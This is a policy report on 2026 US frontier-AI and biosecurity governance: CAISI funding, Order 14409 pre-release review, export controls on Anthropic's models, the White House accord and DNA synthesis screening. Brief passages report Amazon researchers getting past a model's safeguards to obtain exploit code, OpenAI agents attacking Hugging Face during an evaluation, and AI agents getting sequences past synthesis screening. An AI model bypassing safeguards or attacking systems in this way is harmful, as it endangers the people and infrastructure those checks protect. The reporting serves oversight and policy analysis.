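Congress gave the center $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The number of evaluations grew substantially without an increase in this funding.

Some reports put the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million. Transformer reached that figure by including $5 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal pool of money for upgrading government technology. The $5 million is half of a $10 million loan that the center receives over two years. Without the loan, the center's funding is about $10 million. Both totals are correct, but the lower one is the better guide to what the center can rely on, because the loan runs out.

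Whether the loan is counted also explains most of the disagreement over how the center's budget compares with that of its closest counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put the center's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer gave the institute almost six times the center's funding. Eight times $10 million, the center's budget without the loan, is $80 million, and six times $15 million, its budget with the loan, is $90 million, so the two sources roughly agree on the British budget.

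According to Transformer, the British institute also has more than three times as many staff. If both ratios are right, it has nearly twice as much money per employee.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources", because people who can test frontier models earn far more in the private sector. The center has still attracted some of them, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models with human intentions at OpenAI. He is the center's head of AI safety, a title it kept after dropping "safety" from its own name. Representative Obernolte thinks the center will eventually need close to $100 million a year, slightly more than the British institute receives. His bill to write the center into law would provide $20 million.

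The British institute has no power to regulate developers either, but its effect on them is easier to see. Transformer noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American center found. The center may have found some too, since a developer can fix a problem without announcing who reported it. But there is little public evidence of the center changing a model, and the halt to its reports makes such evidence harder to get.

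OpenAI, at least, wants the center to have more money and responsibility. This may be a sign that the center's testing is useful. OpenAI may also prefer the center to security agencies, because developers have reason to fear that those agencies would be quicker to delay a release than a civilian office they already know.

### Independence or influence

In October, Reuters reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by early November the administration had asked officials at the center to report informally to a White House office.

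Critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that nonpartisan technical experts should do the testing. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objected to the secrecy that comes with treating model safety as a national security matter. He said this approach overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights, and that officials should explain such important decisions publicly.

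Supporters answer that officials can ignore an independent office that is far from decision-makers. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. The events of June support that view, and people close to the president may also find it easier to get funding from Congress.

The British institute is the supporters' best example. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works closely with the country's cybersecurity agency. Its findings still appear in developers' system cards. A testing body can therefore be close to political leaders and still have its results published, provided that the leaders allow it.

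The White House was able to remove a director and stop the reports while the center answered to Commerce, so the old arrangement did not protect the center's independence very well. Closer ties to the White House have not brought it much influence so far, either. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center around April, about six months before the October report. If that is right, the halt to publication and the center's marginal role in the Anthropic decision both came after the invitation.

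The center would therefore lose less independence in the move than critics suggest, because it had little to begin with. But so far it has only been promised influence, and an office that cannot publish cannot show that its advice was sound when officials ignore it. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted relying on private evaluators instead. The same problem weakens the case for that approach, because developers can limit what those evaluators see or stop using them.

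## Federal access before release and the White House accord

In June 2026 President Trump set up a second voluntary arrangement, led mainly by security agencies, alongside the Commerce Department's model testing. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law against two of Anthropic's models, and the company took them offline. In September the leaders of six companies signed an accord with Trump, promising to check their own systems and bring in outside auditors.

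### What Order 14409 asks of developers

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a four-step process.

1. The Treasury and security agencies build a classified benchmark of how capable AI models are at advanced cyber operations. A model that reaches a set threshold is a covered frontier model.
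2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still working on meets that definition. The director of the NSA decides, in consultation with White House officials and other agencies.
3. If the answer is yes, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

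The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait much longer. The delay gives defenders a head start. The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. The Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal year 2027 funding for the clearinghouse, according to the Congressional Research Service.

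A developer that refuses to take part faces no penalty under the order. Nothing in Section 3, which sets up the process, authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. That clause limits only how officials can interpret Section 3. Another section preserves the powers that agencies already have by law, so an agency with a licensing power from Congress could still use it.

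The White House had considered a tougher system. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the options in early May included a formal government review of all new models, though some officials wanted the government to have first access without the power to block a release. Infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the program should be then delayed the order for weeks.

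The draft that the White House abandoned in May reportedly had a 90-day window, while OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for about 14 days. Those figures deserve some caution because they come from PixelMind AI, an automated news digest relaying Axios. If they are right, the final 30-day window was much closer to what the companies wanted. Yet BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, described the signed order as practically the same as the delayed draft. Both accounts can be true because the government kept its role in setting the standard and helping to choose the partners.

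### A framework the public cannot read

The agencies finished the framework by its August deadline, according to a White House official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The administration went over the framework with leading developers on August 4 but decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

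Most of what is known comes from people who attended the briefings or heard about them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The last condition could cover more than cyberattacks, but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". A month later the definition was no clearer, and one source told Axios that it amounted to the government telling developers "you know what I mean" (*Scoop*, 2026).

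Developers are supposed to submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies review it. The model stays in a high-security environment where the hosts log all access, and the company's employees may have only limited use of it. The limit on employee use, if the reports are accurate, addresses a danger that the attack on Hugging Face exposed, since one of the models involved was unreleased. But the limit would apply only late in development, and OpenAI's agents attacked during an evaluation, when a developer might not yet have submitted anything.

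The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework explicitly states that nothing restricts such models once they are released. This makes little difference for foreign models, because the government can test them anyway, as it did with DeepSeek V4, but it is a serious gap for American developers. Review before release matters most for open-weight models, because a company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous but cannot recall weights that people have already copied.

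CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the framework's text was still unpublished and that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra. By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies for the records (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government soon handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the National Cyber Director's office later declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with the group. No public version appears to have been released by early December.

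If the benchmark were public, developers could train their models to do well or badly on its tasks. There is no such risk in publishing the basic rules on who should submit a model, how long a review takes and who conducts it. A small developer that was not at the August meeting needs those rules to know whether the framework applies to it.

### Eighteen days of export controls

The government's strongest intervention of 2026 came before the framework existed. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two models share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for cyber defense.

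Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department signed by Secretary Lutnick.

The letter required a license before foreign nationals could use either model, including those in the United States and those working for Anthropic. It did not cover American users, but Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

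Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which requires a single company to get a license for particular exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation usually needs, as Lawfare explained. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds the department gave. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia.

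Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear of foreign spies a factual basis. The legal theory was much weaker. Commerce had apparently never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also concluded, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think it lacks that power now. The letter also covered every foreign person worldwide, although the regulation it cited concerns particular countries.

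An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. Because Commerce lifted the controls within weeks, the courts may never rule on whether the department had the authority to impose them.

On June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organizations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees, from the controls on Mythos but not Fable. On June 30, after 18 days, he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. In return, the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releases of these and future models, according to Lutnick's letter in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic also offered government testers earlier access, computing power, and staff to work alongside them.

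Anthropic disputed that there had been any emergency. It reported that every model it tested, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report. The company had an interest in this conclusion, but others could check it because many of the models it named were publicly available. The government published no technical evidence in reply. Anthropic also said that testers at the Commerce Department's center had found both its old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If this account is accurate, the government's own specialists gave little support to the shutdown.

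In response to the intervention, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also made Fable refuse harmless coding requests more often. Few federal actions since the turn to competitiveness have affected a developer's safeguards so directly, and this one relied on an export power that Congress did not design for chatbots.

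### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman to make sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

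OpenAI agreed. On June 26 it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners, and Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). The company supplied the partners' names, and officials gave feedback. OpenAI released the model more widely in July.

The government was stricter here than OpenAI's safety framework. In the company's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, found the beginnings of browser exploits but did not produce a working one, so OpenAI did not rate it Critical for cyber capability. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Altman called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

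### What "voluntary" meant after June

OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. It had reportedly been working with the administration on the release since before the letter to Anthropic, which gives the claim some support. But when the request became public, Anthropic's models had been offline for almost two weeks, so OpenAI could see what might happen to a company that released a model without the government's approval.

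Neither intervention followed the process in Order 14409. The NSA director had not designated a covered frontier model, and the classified benchmark was not due until August. Lutnick signed one restriction, and two White House offices requested the other.

Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result "effectively a backdoor licensing regime" (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called it an informal licensing system without consistent rules. Both descriptions are fair for June but fit the later framework less well, because it gives reviewers no power to stop a release and no developer is publicly known to have suffered for refusing to take part.

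The threat behind the framework depends on a legal theory that a court might reject. It also applies only to foreign users, so a developer that could verify nationality could keep serving Americans. But most frontier developers sell their models worldwide and would lose customers in even a brief shutdown. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

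For developers, this may be worse than an explicit licensing law. A license would come with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal, whereas a company that cooperates voluntarily has no decision to challenge. Order 14409 also provides that it creates no enforceable rights against the government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute.

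### The accord of September 29

On September 29 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta signed although it had no testing agreement in May, while Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord.

The accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), contains four promises. On December 3, members of the administration's AI task force met with the companies and set dates for the promises, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

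| Promise | Milestone |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form it by December 31, 2026 |
| Assessments by an independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
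| An independent board committee that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes problems | "Will aim" to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The accord covers more dangers than the benchmark in Order 14409. It names biosecurity and chemical threats as well as cybersecurity, and requires the companies to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That wording fits the attack on Hugging Face better than the definitions in California's SB 53 do.

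The accord is not legally binding and states no penalty for companies that miss a date, though Trump called it "morally binding". The text says only that "it may make sense to codify" the steps later. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. For example, OpenAI already had a board committee that oversaw safety decisions, and Anthropic commissioned outside reviews. Companies that had done less may have to change more to meet the accord.

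In substance, the accord revives the promises of outside oversight that several developers made to the Biden administration, so it counts as relabeled. The board committees and dates make it more specific than a general promise to welcome oversight.

Trump said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Gizmodo reported that on October 4 he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force. The AI task force that met the companies in December is presumably the same body. It can ask the companies for progress, but the accord gives it no power to sanction them. Clayton's appointment puts an intelligence official in charge of promises that depend partly on public trust.

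The external audits are the most promising part and the hardest to do well. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research said it was very difficult to use tests to learn much about how a model behaves in other settings. Auditors also have a conflict of interest when they depend on the companies they assess, and no uniform rules protect them.

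Illinois's audit rules will deal with part of this problem from 2028. The accord's auditors should start a year earlier, but its four promises contain no comparable rules on financial ties, access to documents or publication. If a company chooses an accommodating auditor and keeps the report private, outsiders will learn little more than that an audit took place.

### The case for cooperation and its critics

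The administration mainly argues that cooperation improves security without slowing American companies down. Trump wrote in Order 14409 that the United States leads in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". At the signing of the accord, he said companies understood they had to police themselves.

Cooperation has practical advantages. The administration produced a testing framework in two months, while Congress has yet to pass a frontier safety law. Developers know their models best, and they may share more with a partner than with a regulator that could punish them. The Congressional Research Service judged that early review could help agencies find vulnerabilities and possible abuses sooner. It also warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part or 30 days prove too short.

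The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The order is ambiguous about the director's role. It has several agencies build the benchmark and set the threshold, then assigns "such a determination" to the director, which could mean setting the threshold, ruling on a particular model, or both. On any of these readings, the NSA helps write a secret test and its director makes the final decision.

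Mistakes in setting the threshold would be hard for anyone outside the government to detect. If it were too high, a dangerous model would go straight to the public. If it were too low, companies would lose weeks over harmless models. The NSA's missions of defending American systems and spying on foreign ones can also conflict, and a model that finds unknown software flaws is useful for both.

The federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the benchmark, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The centers have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. But they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. Published criteria would be simpler to introduce and would reveal nothing about the test. They would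 also help smaller firms that suspect officials of favoring large ones.

The lack of enforcement is a harder problem, because better procedures cannot solve it. Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NEPM that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw the accord as a balance that leaves room for innovation in both safety and capabilities. His argument applies more strongly to testing methods, which are still changing quickly, than to the duty to test. A law could require an independent audit and let the auditor choose the methods.

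If a developer wrote the accord's promises into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, California could fine it for breaking them. None of the four promises requires a developer to include them in its framework.

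## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Synthesis screening deals with companies that sell custom DNA and RNA, which a person would need to turn a dangerous biological design into something physical. The White House accord, the government's tests and the state laws deal instead with AI models and the companies that build them. The Trump administration replaced Biden's screening rules 15 months later than planned, but the new rules, issued in November 2026, are stricter. Their main requirement had not taken effect by early December.

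### Why the purchase is a control point

An AI model can explain a laboratory procedure or propose a genetic design, but a person who wants to build a virus also needs genetic material, which many laboratories order online. The danger has been clear since 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Private companies then began to develop safeguards, and the federal government followed.

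ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls DNA suppliers one of the few chokepoints between digital knowledge and actual biological capability. Lack of expertise used to stop many people who might have wanted to do harm. But AI systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about lab procedures, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. If AI makes that expertise easier to get, controls on materials will have to stop more of these people.

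Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed an open letter, published on June 3, 2026, that asked Congress to make screening and recordkeeping mandatory (GEN's *Open Letter* (2026)). The work would fall mainly on DNA suppliers rather than AI developers, so the three executives gave up little by supporting it. But many suppliers also want a mandate, even though they would have to pay for it.

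### How a supplier screens an order

A customer sends the supplier a sequence of letters that stand for nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA and RNA. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins to find sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic code linked to something dangerous. The supplier also checks who the customer is.

If the software finds a match, the supplier's staff investigate the customer, their institution and the intended use. They then decide whether to fill, delay or refuse the order. This step takes judgment, because a vaccine researcher can have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

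Many large suppliers already screen orders voluntarily. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA supplier, describes the common protocol that companies developed through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group. He calls the system useful but largely based on honor. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a supplier that skips it may win the business. Gammack's company would benefit from a law that imposed the same costs on its competitors, but he could still be right about the incentive.

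Screening software also needs regular updates. An October 2025 study in *Science* found that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could get past the software in computer tests, and screening companies released fixes before the study appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

### The 2024 framework

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the first federal screening requirements in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on April 29, 2024. President Biden had asked for them in Executive Order 14110, and the framework presented them as a way to manage the risks of AI in biology.

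The framework required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that followed it, but did not regulate suppliers directly. Suppliers mostly attested to their own compliance by signing a statement. The funding condition was due to apply from April 26, 2025, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Trump rescinded Order 14110, which had created the framework, before that date, but the framework remained in place.

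*Providers* (2025), from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, explains that suppliers were supposed to check every overlapping stretch of 200 nucleotides in an order. An order of 1,000 nucleotides contains 801 of these stretches. Because each one is checked, a dangerous part can trigger a review even if the rest of the order is harmless.

The framework also scheduled stricter rules for October 13, 2026. Suppliers would have to try to detect additional sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they did not come from an organism or toxin the government already regulated. Manufacturers would have to build screening into benchtop synthesizers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *FAQs*.

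### Fifteen months without a replacement

On May 5, 2025, nine days after the framework's start date, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. Much of the order concerned gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, but it also required OSTP to "revise or replace" the screening framework within 90 days, by August 3, 2025.

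The administration did not object to screening itself. Order 14292 asked for a "commonsense approach" that would encourage suppliers to screen effectively. It also required proposals within 180 days for legislation to cover research without federal funding, according to ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025). In July 2025 the AI Action Plan called for requiring federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers.

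After OSTP missed the August deadline, it became hard to tell what buyers and suppliers had to do. The Health Department's preparedness office, ASPR, said on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that agencies would revise or replace the framework and that it would update the page once a new one was available. ChinaTalk wrote that the administration had "nixed" the old framework. Yet on October 2, Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, treated the stricter rules due on October 13 as still coming into force and noted that the government had not issued the guidance suppliers needed to apply them.

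The official wording supports Ram's reading better than ChinaTalk's, because an instruction to replace a rule does not by itself repeal the rule. The difference may have mattered little to suppliers, because without guidance they had no clear way to know which additional sequences the government expected them to catch.

### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on November 5, 2026. Like the framework, it applies to people and organizations that receive federal life sciences funding. They will be allowed to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesizers, only from companies that qualify as "Adherent Suppliers".

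To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software or a service that NIST has verified, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The 50-nucleotide figure determines which orders need screening, whereas the framework's figure of 200 set the length of each stretch to compare.

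The biggest change is who checks the suppliers. NIST will write the screening standards and maintain the list of sequences of concern. It will also test screeners and suppliers by acting as an attacker would. The Health Department, working with the Department of Agriculture, will publish the list of Adherent Suppliers, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from CITI Program, a company that trains researchers in compliance. A university will therefore be able to look up a supplier instead of relying on its own statement.

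The framework asked suppliers to report suspicious orders, but the verified screeners will now report flagged orders directly to agencies such as the FBI. These reports give investigators a chance to find out whether a buyer refused by one supplier is trying others, which a refusal alone would not stop.

The penalties apply to the buyers. A researcher or institution that violates the policy can lose federal funding immediately and be ineligible for it for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to supervise purchases centrally. The policy also makes compliance relevant to federal payments under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, so an institution that took grant money while hiding a violation might also face a fraud case.

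Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on a *Science* article. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said the policy would make misuse harder but found some of its key wording vague.

Resources are the policy's weakest point. NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy said it was uncertain whether the money would come. NIST also has a lot to do in a short time. If it verifies screeners late or tests them superficially, the public list of suppliers will be of little use. Esvelt also expects the policy to create a lot of work for biosafety officers at research institutions.

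The federal rule counts as relabeled because its central requirement is still that federally funded buyers use suppliers that screen. The category understates the change, though, since verification and penalties make the new policy stronger than Biden's framework. The stated reason for the rule has also changed, since Biden's version came from an order on AI and Trump's came from an order on biological research.

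The policy places no duties on AI developers, so any change in conduct would have to come from DNA suppliers. It is too early to see one because the government is phasing in the requirements over 340 days, and the policy takes full effect around October 11, 2027.

The new policy has replaced the 2024 framework, but as of November 30 the requirement to buy from Adherent Suppliers had not started. The Health Department's 2023 screening guidance stays in place until the new policy is fully implemented, but it is voluntary. Until the requirement starts, many federally funded laboratories will depend on the same voluntary screening as before. They can prepare by asking which of their suppliers plan to qualify.

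### Bills that would cover the whole market

An administration can attach conditions to federal money without a new law, but it needs authority from Congress to regulate sales between private parties. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote in 2025 that Congress should more clearly authorize regulation of DNA synthesis, including benchtop machines.

Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) on January 29, 2026. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules requiring suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen both orders and customers, whether or not the buyer had federal funding.

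Suppliers would also have to pass an assessment that includes audits, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. Civil penalties could reach $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company. The bill would also require suppliers to support a way to detect when a customer has split an order among several companies, without exposing customers' private data. A supplier cannot detect this alone because it sees only its own orders.

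Other parts of S. 3741 go beyond DNA orders. NIST would run a "sandbox" for testing biosecurity tools before the government builds rules around them, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The executive branch would review which agencies oversee which biological risks, plan how to close the gaps, and begin carrying out the plan within existing law. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026) traces the bill partly to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which recommended reforming this oversight.

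The House also has a bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. It is probably the bill that ChinaTalk describes as narrower than the Senate's and attributes to August Pfluger, a Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat. Neither S. 3741 nor H.R. 10197 had become law by mid-November. Like the FRONTIER Act, both will expire with the current Congress.

NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. It suggests giving Commerce one year to issue binding rules, so even if Congress acted in early 2027, private buyers might not face a screening requirement until early 2028. NTI also wants NIST to test whether screeners can recognize AI-designed sequences.

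Both safety advocates and people concerned with competitiveness support mandatory screening, which helps explain why the idea survived the change of administration. Senator Tom Cotton's office promised in *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026) that the bill would "ensure American leadership in biosecurity". *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, argues that a mandate would protect domestic industry because suppliers that refused to screen would lose access to the world's largest market for synthetic DNA.

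However, a mandate protects careful American suppliers from careless ones only if the government enforces it against foreign companies too. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also warns of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies gain too much influence over the rules. For instance, established suppliers could push for requirements that new competitors cannot afford. Public standards and government testing reduce that risk but do not remove it.

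A California bill, AB 1864, would impose similar requirements within the state. Gammack credits the state for acting but prefers a national law, because buyers could get around differing state rules. His case for a national rule is stronger than the AI industry's case against state transparency laws, because a buyer can order DNA from a supplier in another state, while a large AI developer can hardly avoid doing business in California.

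Congress has not closed the gap through its annual defense authorization acts either, and in mid-November NTI was still calling for a law to cover private buyers. The BIOSECURE Act concerns who supplies American laboratories, rather than what they order and why, which is the focus of synthesis screening. The White House budget office is due to publish the act's list of "biotechnology companies of concern" by December 18, 2026, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026), as part of a broader effort to restrict business with Chinese biotechnology companies.

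### Who remains outside the rules

Suppose that in November 2027 a university laboratory with a federal life sciences grant and a startup with only private investors order the same DNA sequence. The university has to use an Adherent Supplier, which must screen the order and verify the customer, but the startup can use any supplier, including one that does neither. If both use the same Adherent Supplier, it may well screen both orders, but the policy does not clearly require it to screen the startup's.

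The White House wrote that agencies should carry out the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders". NTI found no details or enforcement to support that aim. A supplier with many university customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, and Esvelt hopes that companies will. A supplier with only private customers has little incentive to pay for screening, so someone planning an attack would have good reason to look for one.

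Foreign suppliers are harder for the United States to regulate. China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk, and a customer turned away in the United States could try a more permissive country. Hopkins notes similar efforts to promote screening in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. She argues that American purchasing rules could spread screening further, because foreign suppliers may adopt it to keep American customers. That incentive works only on suppliers that want American customers. ChinaTalk has proposed adding screening to the US-China talks on AI, arguing that it is fairly easy to verify and would require neither country to give up much.

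Screening also covers only one route to a dangerous pathogen. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said that there are many ways to modify DNA without making it from scratch, and that the government should spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals. Screening is still useful, because a supplier that stops an order makes an attack harder.

Technology is also making screening harder. Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity work, says in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) that checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough, and that the abilities of AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate without further fixes. By 2030, Sentinel wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. It supports the new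 policy but says it would give screening a lower priority if technical change made screening less reliable.

Suppliers can do least about benchtop synthesizers, because a laboratory with its own machine does not need to order DNA. The 2024 framework covered sales of these machines. The new policy goes further and requires machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited offline use allowed under conditions NIST has checked. But according to Gronvall, the policy applies only to new machines and leaves many older ones in use. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back. Monrad and colleagues wrote in November that, as far as they could tell, nobody was working full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

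## Measuring and limiting what AI models add to biological risk

Screening can stop a dangerous DNA order, but a person planning an attack also needs to know what to order and what to do with it. AI developers and government testers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other tools, such as a search engine.

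### How researchers measure uplift

The cheapest method is to test models with a set of questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, written by the nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 questions about fixing laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts who took parts of it averaged 22 percent, while recent models scored 55 to 61 percent on their own. Yet biology novices who used AI scored only 28 percent, so a model can evidently contain knowledge that a novice fails to get from it.

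Some newer tests have models carry out tasks themselves. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could write code for laboratory robots, design DNA fragments and get sequences past synthesis screening. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three tasks, although the agents did worse when published knowledge was not enough. The tasks were all done on computers, so the results cannot show whether anyone could carry out the laboratory work that follows.

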